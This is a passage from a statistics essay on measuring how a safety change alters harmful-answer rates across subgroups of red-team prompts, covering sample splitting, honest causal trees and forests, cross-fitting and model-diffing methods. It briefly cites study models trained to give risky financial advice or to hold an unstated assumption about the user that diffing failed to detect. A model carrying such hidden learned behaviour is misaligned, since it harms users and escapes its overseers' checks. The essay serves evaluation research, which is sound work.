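|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model stayed on topic more and rejected harm more consistently. The edited model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because some edited facts involved places such as Tirana. It also turned prompts into questionnaires and was more likely to justify deception. Unlearning left more BOLD sentences incomplete or factually wrong, but none of the hypotheses that passed mentioned Harry Potter. Unlearning also produced the fewest findings, despite getting the most judgments per hypothesis.

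The AUCs in the table are probably too high, because each average includes only hypotheses that passed, and the team used the same judgments to select those hypotheses and to compute their AUCs. This is another case of the winner's curse, even though the team didn't use this data to write the hypotheses. When the team tested the same hypotheses on prompts from other groups, the average for unlearning on BOLD fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Some of that drop may reflect real differences between groups rather than the winner's curse.

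The p-values for TruthfulQA may also be too small. Its 817 questions form 15 clusters of about 54 each before the split, so 120 or more judgments per hypothesis must reuse questions, but the rank test treats every judgment as independent. The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the scoring model. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 hypotheses passed per prompt source with Qwen3-Next, compared with 14 with Gemini.

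The pipeline lets some held-out results influence later hypotheses. After every ten hypotheses that pass a provisional test, it summarizes their themes and tells GPT-5 to look for different ones. But each new hypothesis is still tested on held-out prompts from its own group, so this shouldn't make a false one much more likely to pass.

For a developer studying a safety change, the main limitation is that the pipeline validates descriptions of how responses differ but doesn't measure how much the harmful rate fell. On Persona's narcissism statements, distillation changed the model's probability of agreeing by only about 4 points, but the hypothesis had an AUC of 0.90 because the new model analyzed the statements step by step. Across the Persona categories, AUC was almost uncorrelated with the size of the change in agreement. To estimate a subgroup effect, the developer would still need harm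 scores from prompts that weren't used to choose the subgroup.

### BehaviorBox and model diffing

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word in a large collection, they combine an embedding of its context with the probability each model gave it. They scale up the probabilities to make up 70% of the combined input's magnitude, and a neural network finds recurring features in these inputs. They keep the features with a large gap between the two models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels them.

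They find, filter and label the features on the same text, without holding any out. This reuse matters less than it would for harm scores, because a model's probability for a given word in a given context involves no random sampling. The gaps are therefore real for that text, but may be smaller in new text. The gaps also don't directly measure harm, since a model can give a sentence high probability without ever writing it in an answer.

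Model diffing methods search for unexpected differences between two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searches the models' internal activity and presents its method as a first step to be followed by rigorous validation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) include some of that validation in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They compared two methods that use only the models' responses, finding hypotheses on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and testing them on 500 others.

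For each held-out pair of responses, a judge gives 1 if the behavior appears more in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it appears more in the other model, and 0 if it appears in neither. These are the same three values that a paired difference can take. *Frequency* $f$ is the share of pairs with a score other than 0, and *accuracy* $a$ is the share of those pairs with a score of 1. The average score is therefore

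$$f(2a - 1).$$

One model in the study had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs), so the average difference was 3.4 points. The hypothesis that a different model made more factual errors was only 72% accurate but had a frequency of 26.5%, so the average difference was about 12 points. This average is closer to a subgroup effect than Pope and colleagues' AUC is, although it covers all the prompts rather than one kind.

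Kempf and colleagues also report how often the judge accepts a hypothesis on the prompts that produced it, but they treat this only as a consistency check. Neither method discovered that one model had learned in training to assume its user was a woman, because the model never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts.

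## Splitting the prompts: one part to find subgroups, one part to measure them

Pope et al. and Kempf et al. tested their hypotheses on prompts that were not used to generate them. *Sample splitting* applies the same idea to subgroup effects. It is the simplest form of *honest estimation*, in which no result is used both to define a subgroup and to measure its effect.

The procedure has five steps:

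1. Before looking at any answers, divide the prompts at random into a selection part and an estimation part, usually of equal size.
2. Search the selection part for a subgroup, using any method.
3. Write a definition of the subgroup that someone could apply to a new prompt without seeing how either model answered it.
4. Find the prompts in the estimation part that fit the definition. Average their paired differences, and calculate the standard error from the same prompts.
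5. Report the estimate, whatever it turns out to be.

In step 2, the developer can search for groups in any way, including trying hundreds, dropping some and rewriting others, without keeping count. But if the developer publishes the estimate from step 5 only when it looks good, the winner's curse returns.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let $\mathcal{S}$ stand for everything in the selection part, $\hat{G}$ for the subgroup the developer chose there, and $m$ for the number of estimation prompts that belong to it. Suppose the prompts are independent draws from a wider population. Then, with the sums running over those $m$ prompts,

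$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \hat{G}} D_i \,\Big|\, \mathcal{S}, m\right] &= \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \hat{G}} \mathbb{E}\left[D_i \mid i \in \hat{G},\, \mathcal{S}\right] \\
&= \tau^{\text{wide}}_{\hat{G}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line only moves the expectation inside the sum. The second line holds because the selection part $\mathcal{S}$ determines $\hat{G}$. Once we know $\mathcal{S}$, $\hat{G}$ is a fixed group, and the estimation prompts in it are fresh draws from that group.

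The proof doesn't show that the developer chose a good group. In the running example, where the safety change does nothing, the category that looks best of the ten on the selection part has an average gain of about 22 points there and an average gain of zero, the correct value, on the estimation part.

For the fixed-set target, the estimate is unbiased for the true effect on the group's estimation prompts, but not always for the effect on the whole group. A category is more likely to be chosen if the prompts on which the change works best happened to fall in the selection part, which leaves the less responsive prompts for estimation. A team that cares only about its fixed set can instead run all 300 prompts again and measure the chosen group on the new answers, because their noise is independent of the noise in the old ones.

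### What the split costs in the running example

Dividing each category of 30 prompts in half leaves 15 to measure the effect in the chosen category. A paired difference has a variance of 0.32, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.32/15} \approx 0.146$. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors each way, or about ±29 percentage points. A developer who had named the category in advance could have used all 30 prompts, narrowing the interval to about ±20 points.

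An interval of ±29 points is very wide when the old model's harmful rate is only 20%. Even a change that eliminated harmful answers would lower the rate by 20 points. The interval would then narrow to about ±20 points, because the new model's scores would no longer vary, but its upper end would still be at about zero.

Splitting also makes it harder to choose the right category. Suppose the change eliminates harmful answers in one category and has no effect in the other nine. If the developer chooses using all 30 prompts per category, the category that improved has the largest estimate about 70% of the time. With 15, this falls to about 45%, so more than half the time the developer gets an unbiased estimate for a category where nothing changed.

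Splitting uses each half of the prompts for only one of the two jobs. The developer can recover some of the lost precision by cross-fitting, which means swapping the halves and averaging the results. *Chiseling* (2025) describes a different approach for clinical trials, which keeps refining its choice of subgroup with further data after the initial split. In one simulation with 1,500 patients, the method's best expected utility (a score for the value of the subgroup it reports) was 38% higher than the best from plain splitting.

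### Honest causal trees

*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) builds sample splitting into decision trees. Its *honest causal tree* uses one sample to choose the splits and a second to estimate the effect in each leaf, the group at the end of a branch. An *adaptive* tree uses all the data for both steps.

The algorithm also takes the second sample into account while it builds the tree. Athey and Imbens start from the average squared error that the leaf estimates will have once they are recomputed from the second sample. Those new estimates will be unbiased, so the algorithm doesn't need to guard against exaggerated ones. It does need to balance the real variation in effects that finer groups can capture against the noisier estimates that smaller groups give.

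Because every red-team prompt has a paired difference, the simpler formula that Athey and Imbens give for predicting an ordinary outcome applies. With $N$ prompts in each part, the algorithm looks for splits that increase

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell} n_\ell \bar{D}_\ell^{\,2} \;-\; \frac{2}{N}\sum_{\ell} s_\ell^2.$$

Here $n_\ell$ is the number of selection prompts in leaf $\ell$, $\bar{D}_\ell$ is their average paired difference, and $s_\ell^2$ is the variance of the paired differences within the leaf. The first term rewards leaves whose effects differ. An ordinary tree algorithm uses only this term, which never gets worse when the tree adds another split. The second term penalizes noise. It has a factor of two because noise both inflates the squared averages in the first term and will affect the new averages from the estimation part.

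In the running example, suppose a yes-or-no feature divides 150 selection prompts evenly. The extra leaf adds $2 \times 0.32/150 \approx 0.0043$ to the penalty, while the first term grows by a quarter of the squared gap between the two sides. The split is therefore worthwhile only if the gap is more than about 13 points. If the safety change does nothing, noise still produces a gap that large 16% of the time. With ten independent features, at least one has such a gap about 82% of the time.

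The algorithm therefore also needs pruning. It grows a large tree, then uses cross-validation to decide which splits to remove. Cross-validation repeatedly builds a tree on most of the selection part and scores it on the rest, so it doesn't use the estimation part. Pruning removes many but not all false splits. If a false split remains, its two sides will usually differ little in the estimation part.

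*Significance-First Splitting* (2026) argues for choosing splits by the statistical significance of the gap and keeping Athey and Imbens's criterion for pruning. Athey and Imbens tested a similar combination in 2015, and its squared error ranged from 1% below to 38% above that of their own trees.

Newer methods can have many more stages and keep the same guarantee. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) finds subgroups in clinical trials by training complex prediction models, using them to label synthetic patients, and then building and pruning a simple tree. These stages all use only the first sample, so the second can still be used to estimate the treatment effect in each leaf as if the leaves had been chosen in advance.

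### What the simulations found

Athey and Imbens tested their trees on simulated trials with known true effects, using three designs with 2, 10 and 20 features. To measure how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data, they compared an adaptive tree, which used the same 1,000 cases to build the tree and estimate the effects, with an honest tree, which used 500 cases to build the tree and another 500 to estimate the effects. The table gives the share of 90% confidence intervals that contained the true effect, and how much larger the honest tree's mean squared error was.

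| Features | Coverage, adaptive | Coverage, honest | Extra squared error from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 90% | about 10% |
| 10 | 81–83% | 89–90% | about 8% |
| 20 | 80–81% | 90% | about 32% |

The adaptive trees' intervals missed the true effect up to twice as often as they should have. The honest trees' intervals missed it about as often as they should in every design, but their estimates were less accurate overall.

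These intervals need no correction for how many splits the algorithm tried in its search. Athey and Imbens write that researchers can report them without worrying about multiple testing, but reporting several groups still raises that problem. If the final tree has eight leaves, each 90% interval has a 10% chance of missing the true effect, so at least one will often be wrong. Simultaneous intervals solve this because they are wide enough to cover all the reported groups together.

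### From trees to forests

A single tree can change a lot when a few cases change, so Wager and Athey (2017) average many honest trees into a *causal forest* in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. Each tree gets a random subsample of the data and can use some of those cases to choose splits and the rest to estimate effects. The forest predicts the effect for a new case by averaging the estimates from the leaf that the case falls into in each tree.

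A single honest tree needs fairly large leaves to average out the noise in each estimate, but a forest can use small leaves because it also averages over many trees. Wager and Athey proved that, under certain conditions, a forest's prediction is approximately normal and centered on the true effect in large samples, so each prediction can have a confidence interval.

A forest predicts an effect for each prompt instead of giving a short list of groups. If a developer ranks the prompts by predicted effect and calls the top fifth a subgroup, they need prompts that no tree has used to measure the effect in that subgroup. Dividing the data within each tree doesn't provide them because, as Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) point out in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, a case that one tree uses only for estimation may help another tree choose its splits.

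### The dispute over accuracy

Honesty is the default in widely used causal forest software. Hou and Fernández-Loría argue that it shouldn't be when the goal is to predict each individual's effect as accurately as possible.

They tested this on 7,500 benchmark datasets, which combine real records from an infant health program with simulated treatments and outcomes, so the true effects are known. Each dataset has 4,802 cases and 58 features. They set aside 496 datasets where neither kind of forest detected any variation in effects. In the remaining 7,004, the adaptive forest was more accurate about 75% of the time. Where the variation in effects was strongest relative to the noise, the honest forest needed up to 27% more data to match it. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, the honest forest needed about 7% less data.

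Hou and Fernández-Loría explain the result with a tree that makes a single split. One feature matters: the treatment has an effect of $\theta$ on people who have it and $-\theta$ on people who don't. The other features are irrelevant. If an honest tree splits on the right feature, its estimate for people with the feature averages $\theta$. If it splits on an irrelevant one, both leaves mix the two kinds of people and the estimate averages zero. For a person with the feature, the average prediction is therefore

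$$\Pr(\text{right split}) \times \theta.$$

If $\theta$ is 10 points and the tree finds the right feature 60% of the time, the prediction averages 6 points. An adaptive tree has more data for choosing the split, so it finds the right feature more often. It also overestimates the effect when it splits on that feature, which partly offsets the low predictions when it splits on the wrong one.

This is consistent with the proof that honest estimates are unbiased, because the proof is about the effect in whichever group the tree chose. The estimate is still biased as a prediction for a particular person, because the tree may have put that person in an uninformative group.

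Which of these matters depends on the developer's aim. For predicting which new prompts need an extra safety filter, errors in individual predictions matter most, and an adaptive forest may be the better choice. To report that the change cut harmful answers to fraud requests by 15 points, with a confidence interval, the developer needs an accurate estimate for that group. Athey and Imbens's finding that adaptive 90% intervals covered the truth only 80–85% of the time is more relevant to this second aim. Hou and Fernández-Loría accept that honesty has better theoretical support for intervals and tests, and suggest that analysts could use an honest forest for those and a separate adaptive forest for individual predictions.

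Even for prediction, the benchmark may be a poor guide to a small red-team set. Its forests trained on 4,000 cases, compared with 150 selection prompts in the running example. The team also left out datasets in which the effect was the same for everyone, where a search for subgroups can find only noise. With a few hundred prompts and harm scores of 0 or 1, a red-team evaluation is probably closer to the weak-signal end of the benchmark, where honesty did better.

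### Groups that are too small

Honest estimation removes the bias from choosing a group, but estimates for small groups can still be imprecise. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, proved that this imprecision can be a serious problem for causal trees, even in a randomized trial where the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

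When effects don't vary, only noise determines which split looks best. Suppose the tree is choosing a cutoff for prompt length. Cutoffs near the middle of the range divide the prompts in almost the same way, so they get similar scores. Near either end, one side has only a few prompts, so moving the cutoff past one more can change that side's average a lot. This gives the algorithm more separate chances to find a large gap by luck near the ends, so it often puts only a handful of prompts in one leaf.

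Cattaneo and colleagues showed that, as a result, a tree's largest error across all possible cases can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. Honesty barely helps, removing only a factor of $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, or about 1.4 for a sample of 1,000. The average error can still be small, because few cases fall into the tiny leaves. Athey and Imbens's criterion also measures average error, so its penalty doesn't depend on the size of a leaf. A leaf with three prompts adds about as much to the penalty as one with 100, because its estimate is much noisier but applies to far fewer prompts.

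In simulations with 1,000 cases and two features, Cattaneo and colleagues found that errors were smallest in the middle of the features' range and grew toward the edges, and that deeper trees had larger errors. They found a similar pattern in data from a job-training trial after shuffling the records to remove any link between participants' features and outcomes.

This criticism applies to reported subgroups as well as individual predictions. An honest estimate from a tiny leaf is still unbiased, but the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong. Suppose the change lowers the harmful rate from 20% to 10% in a leaf with three estimation prompts. About 40% of the time, all three paired differences will be zero. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only zero, even though the true effect is a 10-point reduction.

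The theorem covers trees with no minimum leaf size and features that vary continuously. Yes-or-no features that divide the prompts evenly don't allow such lopsided splits at first, although a deep tree can still end up with tiny leaves. A developer can set a minimum leaf size, as Athey and Imbens did when they required at least 25 treated and 25 untreated cases in each leaf. Since each red-team prompt has an answer from both models, the equivalent would be 25 prompts, which would allow at most six leaves from 150 selection prompts. But the tree then couldn't isolate a real subgroup with fewer than 25 prompts. Cattaneo and colleagues also point out that a fixed minimum doesn't solve the large-sample problem, because the smallest leaves need not grow as the dataset does.

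### Measuring with predictions instead of results

A developer can split the prompts correctly and still get an exaggerated estimate by averaging a model's predictions for the estimation prompts instead of their paired differences. In the running example, a simple model could predict that every prompt has the average paired difference of its category in the selection part. For the best category, that is about 22 points on average. The model then predicts the same 22 points for each of the 15 held-out prompts in that category, so the estimate is also 22 points. The true effect is zero, but the estimate misses this because the calculation never uses the held-out harm scores.

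More generally, if $\hat{f}(x_i)$ is the predicted effect for prompt $i$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \hat{G}} \hat{f}(x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \hat{G}} \tau_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \hat{G}} \left(\hat{f}(x_i) - \tau_i\right).$$

The last term is the average prediction error in the chosen group. It tends to be positive because the developer chose the group for its high predictions.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, showed how large this error can be. They studied algorithms that predict each refugee's chance of employment in every location, then choose the assignment with the highest total predicted employment within each location's capacity. Earlier studies had used predictions to fill in what would have happened in the new locations, and had estimated gains in employment of 22% to 75%.

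The team created synthetic refugees and 43 locations, with characteristics based on one of those studies. A refugee's chance of finding work depended half on the person and half on the location. No location suited one person more than another, so with every location full, no assignment could change the expected employment rate. The team trained prediction models on 33,000 refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others. With the original study's method, the models predicted a gain of around 60%. Honest forests predicted smaller gains in this simulation, but those gains didn't exist either.

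Training a second model on separate data and using it only for evaluation doesn't necessarily help. In another example from the paper, a personal trait affects employment equally in two locations, A and B. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only there. The regression method tends to produce several small coefficients instead of one large one, so it attributes half of the trait's effect to living in B. It then wrongly predicts that people with low values of the trait would do better in A. A second model trained with the same method on the same kind of data has the same error, so its estimates also show the false gain.

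The alternative is to use held-out outcomes. Bastani and colleagues did this by looking at refugees whose actual location happened to match the algorithm's choice, giving more weight to those in locations that few refugees went to. This estimate was unbiased but very noisy, because few refugees matched when there were 43 locations. The noise made the prediction-based estimate look more convincing, even though it was wrong. A red-team developer doesn't have this problem and can average the held-out paired differences.

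Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of papers in the journal *Management Science* and found 55 that used an estimated model to improve a decision and reported the gain. All but two measured the gain with a model's predictions.

The study shows that this way of measuring gains is unreliable, not that refugee matching fails. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data from the original American study, where 34% of refugees had found work. The prediction-based estimate of the gain was 13.2 percentage points, and two estimates that used held-out outcomes were 9.6 and 14.2. The 95% intervals for those two included zero, but most of the team's other estimates were statistically significant. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues,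 2026) reports a trial of about 2,000 cases in Switzerland, in which matching increased the share of months that refugees worked by about 10% over three years.

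## Cross-fitting and what it estimates

*Cross-fitting* repeats sample splitting with the two halves swapped and averages the two estimates. The developer can also split the prompts into more than two equal parts, or *folds*, then hold out each fold once and choose a group using all the others.

Cross-fitting comes from a problem in which every fold gives an estimate of the same number. But a search for subgroups may select a different group in each fold, which makes the average across folds harder to interpret.

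### Cross-fitting in double machine learning

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, use cross-fitting to estimate a single average effect when this requires predictions of other quantities. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a study of MTurk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The study asked whether offering more money gets a task filled sooner. Tasks differ in type and complexity, which can affect both the pay and the waiting time, so the researcher has to adjust for the task's description. A simple model is

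$$Y_i = \theta T_i + g(X_i) + U_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is the (log) waiting time, $T_i$ the (log) pay, $X_i$ the description and $U_i$ noise. The researcher wants to know $\theta$, but has to estimate the function $g$ to get it.

Using machine learning to estimate $g$ can bias $\theta$ in two ways. First, these algorithms smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which makes the predictions systematically wrong in places. Double machine learning reduces this bias by also predicting $T_i$ from $X_i$. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two prediction errors, so if each error is about 0.1, the product is about 0.01.

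The other bias comes from overfitting, when the algorithm partly memorizes the outcomes it trained on. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the predictions are perfect except that they add a small share of whatever $g$ leaves unexplained in each outcome. With 1,000 observations, under their formula, this share can be about 6%. The unexplained part includes the treatment effect, so the predictions absorb that share of the effect and the estimate of $\theta$ is too small by the same percentage. This bias shrinks as the data grow, but more slowly than the standard error does. Cross-fitting removes it by predicting each outcome with a model trained only on the other folds. Both halves estimate the same $\theta$, so averaging their estimates recovers the precision that a single split would lose.

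A developer with paired red-team data needs little of this, because they see both models' answers to every prompt and have nothing to predict. Ahrens and colleagues describe how different reasonable prediction algorithms can give substantially different estimates, and pairing avoids this practical problem too. With paired prompts, the reason for cross-fitting is honest estimation of subgroup effects.

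### When the models answer different prompts

Pairing isn't always possible. A live attacker adapts each message to the model's last answer, so the developer can't replay the same attack on another model. In deployed traffic, each user normally gets an answer from only one model. Without pairs, the developer has to compare different conversations, so the predictions become necessary.

Let $T_i$ be 1 if the new model handled conversation $i$ and 0 if the old one did, and let $X_i$ describe the user's opening request. The developer trains algorithms to predict the harm score under each model, $\hat{m}_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat{m}_{\text{new}}$, and the probability $\hat{e}$ that the conversation went to the new model. A standard estimate of the effect on one conversation is

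$$\hat{\psi}_i = \hat{m}_{\text{old}}(X_i) - \hat{m}_{\text{new}}(X_i) + \frac{(1-T_i)\left(Y_i - \hat{m}_{\text{old}}(X_i)\right)}{1-\hat{e}(X_i)} - \frac{T_i\left(Y_i - \hat{m}_{\text{new}}(X_i)\right)}{\hat{e}(X_i)}.$$

The first two terms predict the effect, and the fractions correct the prediction using the actual harm score. All three predictions come from the other folds. The developer can then average $\hat{\psi}_i$ over a group in place of the paired difference, as long as they also choose the group without using the held-out results.

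If the developer assigns conversations to the two models at random, $\hat{e}$ is known, and the other predictions only reduce noise. In the running example, half the conversations go to each model, and $\hat{\psi}_i$ has a variance of 0.64 even when the predictions are perfect, twice that of a paired difference.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applies this kind of estimate to logs of real conversations with 15 language models to test whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. Refusals are more common for risky requests, whose users tend to leave early anyway, so a simple comparison can exaggerate the effect. For the model Koala-13b, adjusting for the content of the request reduced the apparent loss of users from 21 percentage points to 3. Among the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 points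 in seven and had no clear effect in six.

The predictions come from boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The inputs are an embedding of the request and a score for how risky it is. Kireyev splits the conversations into five folds and makes the prediction for each conversation with trees trained on the four folds that don't contain it. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-4 Turbo for the synopsis of an invented TV episode, got an answer and left. The trees had predicted a 37% chance of another message. The estimate uses this error to correct the predictions for similar requests. If the trees had been trained on this conversation, they would probably have predicted a lower chance, hiding part of the error.

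This study measures the effect of a refusal on users, not of a safety change on harmful answers. It also assumes that nothing outside the inputs affects both refusals and departures, and cross-fitting can't check this. A developer who compares October's traffic under the old model with November's under the new one has the same problem. If a new kind of attacker arrived in November and $X_i$ doesn't identify them, the estimate is biased however carefully the developer divides the data.

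### The procedure for paired prompts

For paired prompts, cross-fitting has five steps:

1. Fix a selection rule, a procedure that takes results and returns a group. An example is "choose the category with the largest average paired difference".
2. Divide the $n$ prompts at random into $L$ folds of $m = n/L$ prompts.
3. Set fold $\ell$ aside and apply the rule to the other folds. Call the chosen group $\hat{G}_\ell$.
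4. Find the prompts in fold $\ell$ that belong to $\hat{G}_\ell$ and average their paired differences. Call this average $\hat{\tau}_\ell$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every fold, then average the results:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{CF}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\hat{\tau}_\ell.$$

With 300 prompts and five folds, for each fold we fit the rule on 240 prompts and estimate the effect on the other 60. Each $\hat{\tau}_\ell$ is an ordinary sample-splitting estimate, so it is unbiased for the effect in $\hat{G}_\ell$ across the wider population of prompts.

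A person who searches for groups by reading responses can't easily follow this procedure. To choose a group for the first fold, they read the responses in all the other folds, and they will remember those responses when those folds become the held-out data. The developer could instead give each search to a different analyst, or to a language model that starts each search with no memory of the others.

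### When the folds choose different groups

In the running example, each category is equally likely to look best in each half, and the noise in the two halves is independent. The same category therefore looks best in both halves with probability 1 in 10. Otherwise, the result averages estimates for two different categories, such as fraud and extremism, and isn't an estimate for either one. Over many repetitions the result averages zero, which is correct. Its standard error is about 12 points, compared with 14.6 for a single split, and would be 10.3 if the two estimates were uncorrelated.

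When the groups are preset categories, the average estimates

$$\sum_g \pi_g \tau_g,$$

where $\tau_g$ is the true effect in category $g$ and $\pi_g$ is the probability that the rule chooses that category from $n - m$ prompts. This quantity describes the selection rule as much as the safety change.

In the earlier example, the change eliminates harmful answers in only one category, where the true effect is 20 points. With two folds, the rule sees half the prompts and chooses that category about 45% of the time, so the average estimates $0.45 \times 20 = 9$ points. With five folds, the rule sees 24 prompts per category and chooses it about 61% of the time, so the average estimates about 12 points. No category has a true effect of 9 or 12 points, and changing the number of folds changes the quantity being estimated.

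Naming a category only when it is selected in both halves brings back the winner's curse. If fraud is selected in both, it had the largest average in each half, so each held-out estimate is also the largest of ten in its own half. In the running example, the cross-fitted estimate averages about 22 points when the selections match and about −2.5 when they differ. These balance out to zero overall, but a developer who publishes only when the selections match will report a large effect that doesn't exist.

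### Targets that depend on the data

Hubbard, Kherad-Pajouh and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Data Adaptive Target Parameters*, define the target as the average true effect in the groups that the folds actually chose:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\tau_{\hat{G}_\ell}.$$

In the example with one improved category and two folds, this target is 20 points if the rule selects the right category in both halves, 10 if in only one, and 0 if in neither. Its average over repetitions of the evaluation is 9 points. The target is more concrete than that average because the developer can list the groups it refers to. But it changes between repetitions, so two teams using the same rule on different prompts may be estimating different quantities.

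*Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* describes a target of this kind in research on chemicals. For a mixture of 15 chemicals, its method looks for the strongest interaction in one part of the data and measures it in another, and can repeat this in each fold. The target is "the top interaction", whichever chemicals it involves.

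Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that an average over several groups may be harder to interpret than a single effect. The average can also be inefficient. If five folds choose five different categories of 30 prompts, cross-fitting measures each category on only about six prompts. Measuring each category on all 30 could cut the variance to as little as a fifth, but it would reuse the results that selected the category. Hubbard and colleagues show that this reuse can work in large samples if the search isn't too flexible, but their result offers little assurance with 30 prompts per category.

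### Sorted groups

Defining each fold's groups by rank makes them more comparable across folds. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) propose estimating sorted group average treatment effects (GATES). An algorithm predicts the effect for each case. The researcher ranks the cases by predicted effect, divides the ranking into quantile groups, such as fifths, and uses held-out outcomes to estimate the average effect in each group.

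The estimates are valid even if the predictions are poor, because the predictions only determine which group each prompt goes into. This is useful because, with many features, it may be impossible to estimate the effect on each prompt reliably without strong assumptions. If the algorithm predicts badly, the safety change will have similar effects across the groups.

With sorted groups, every fold measures the fifth of prompts with the largest predicted effects, but those prompts can be very different from fold to fold. The same algorithm might put mostly fraud prompts at the top after training on some folds and mostly hate prompts after training on others.

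Imai and Li (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, work out what cross-fitting estimates for such groups. Let $F$ be the algorithm, $\hat{s}$ the scoring rule it produces from $n - m$ training cases, and $K$ the number of groups, with group $K$ having the highest scores. For paired prompts, their target for group $k$ is

$$\tau_k(F, n-m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\{\tau_i \mid \hat{s} \text{ puts prompt } i \text{ in group } k\}\Big].$$

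The inner average is over the prompts in the wider population that a particular scoring rule would put in group $k$. The outer average is over all the training sets of that size the developer could have drawn. Hubbard and colleagues' target covers only the groups produced by the folds actually used.

Imai and Li show how much the target depends on the amount of data. They simulated randomized experiments with 58 features and used five-fold cross-fitting with a causal forest. The table gives the true values of the target, so the differences between columns are not sampling noise.

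| Fifth of cases, by predicted effect | 100 cases | 500 cases | 2,500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.21 |
| Second | 4.17 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| Middle | 4.29 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Fourth | 4.40 | 4.80 | 4.95 |
| Highest | 4.57 | 5.09 | 5.64 |

The treatment is equally effective in all three columns. With only 100 cases, the forest's estimates barely distinguish those who benefit most, so the highest and lowest groups differ by 0.6, compared with 3.4 when there are 2,500 cases. A developer who finds little difference between sorted groups in a small red-team set therefore can't conclude that the safety change works equally well on all prompts.

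### The estimator and its variance

In Imai and Li's setting, each person gets either the treatment or the control. Within each fold and group, their estimator subtracts the control outcomes from the treated ones, scaling each total by the number of people in that arm. With paired prompts, it becomes an average of paired differences:

$$\hat{\tau}_k^{\,\ell} = \frac{K}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{fold } \ell}\hat{f}_k^{\,\ell}(x_i)\,D_i, \qquad \hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\hat{\tau}_k^{\,\ell}.$$

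Here $\hat{f}_k^{\,\ell}(x_i)$ is 1 if the scoring rule from the other folds puts prompt $i$ in group $k$, and 0 otherwise. With 300 prompts, five folds and five groups, each group has 12 prompts in each fold and 60 in total.

Imai and Li's variance formula starts with the noise in the treated and control outcomes within a single fold. It then adjusts for the fact that the held-out data determine the cutoffs between groups. Each group has a fixed size, so including one case makes another less likely to be included. The formula also adds the variation in the group's true effect across training sets, since different training sets produce different groups. It then subtracts the amount by which averaging over the folds reduces the variance.

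For paired prompts, the treated and control noise combine into the variance of the paired differences, $\sigma_k^2$, within the group. The adjustment for the fixed number of places is then mostly absorbed into this term, which gives approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}_k) \approx \frac{\sigma_k^2}{m/K} + \text{Var}\big(\tau_k(\hat{s})\big) - \frac{L-1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}(S_k^2).$$

Here $\tau_k(\hat{s})$ is the true effect in group $k$ under one scoring rule, and $S_k^2$ is the variance of the estimates across the $L$ folds. In the running example, the first term is $0.32/12$, which gives a standard error of about 16 points for one fold. The middle term is zero because every group has a true effect of zero. If the five folds' estimates were uncorrelated, the last term would remove four-fifths of the variance, leaving a standard error of 7.3 points. Correlation between them makes $S_k^2$ smaller,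 so the last term removes less of the variance.

Imai and Li also applied the method to a job program with 722 participants, using three folds and a causal forest. The fifth of participants with the highest predicted benefit gained about $4,600 in annual earnings, but the second-highest fifth lost $2,600 and the middle fifth gained $5,300. If the ranking is good, the effects should rise with predicted benefit. Their test didn't reject the hypothesis that the ranking was correct, but the test is conservative, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking was good.

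### When the only features are a few categories

The theory behind the method assumes that the average effect doesn't jump at the cutoffs between groups. This is plausible when the score combines many continuous features, but much less so when the algorithm's only input is which of ten categories a prompt belongs to. All 30 prompts in a category then get the same score, and the developer has to break the ties at random. With ten equal categories and five groups, every cutoff falls between two categories, where the effect can jump.

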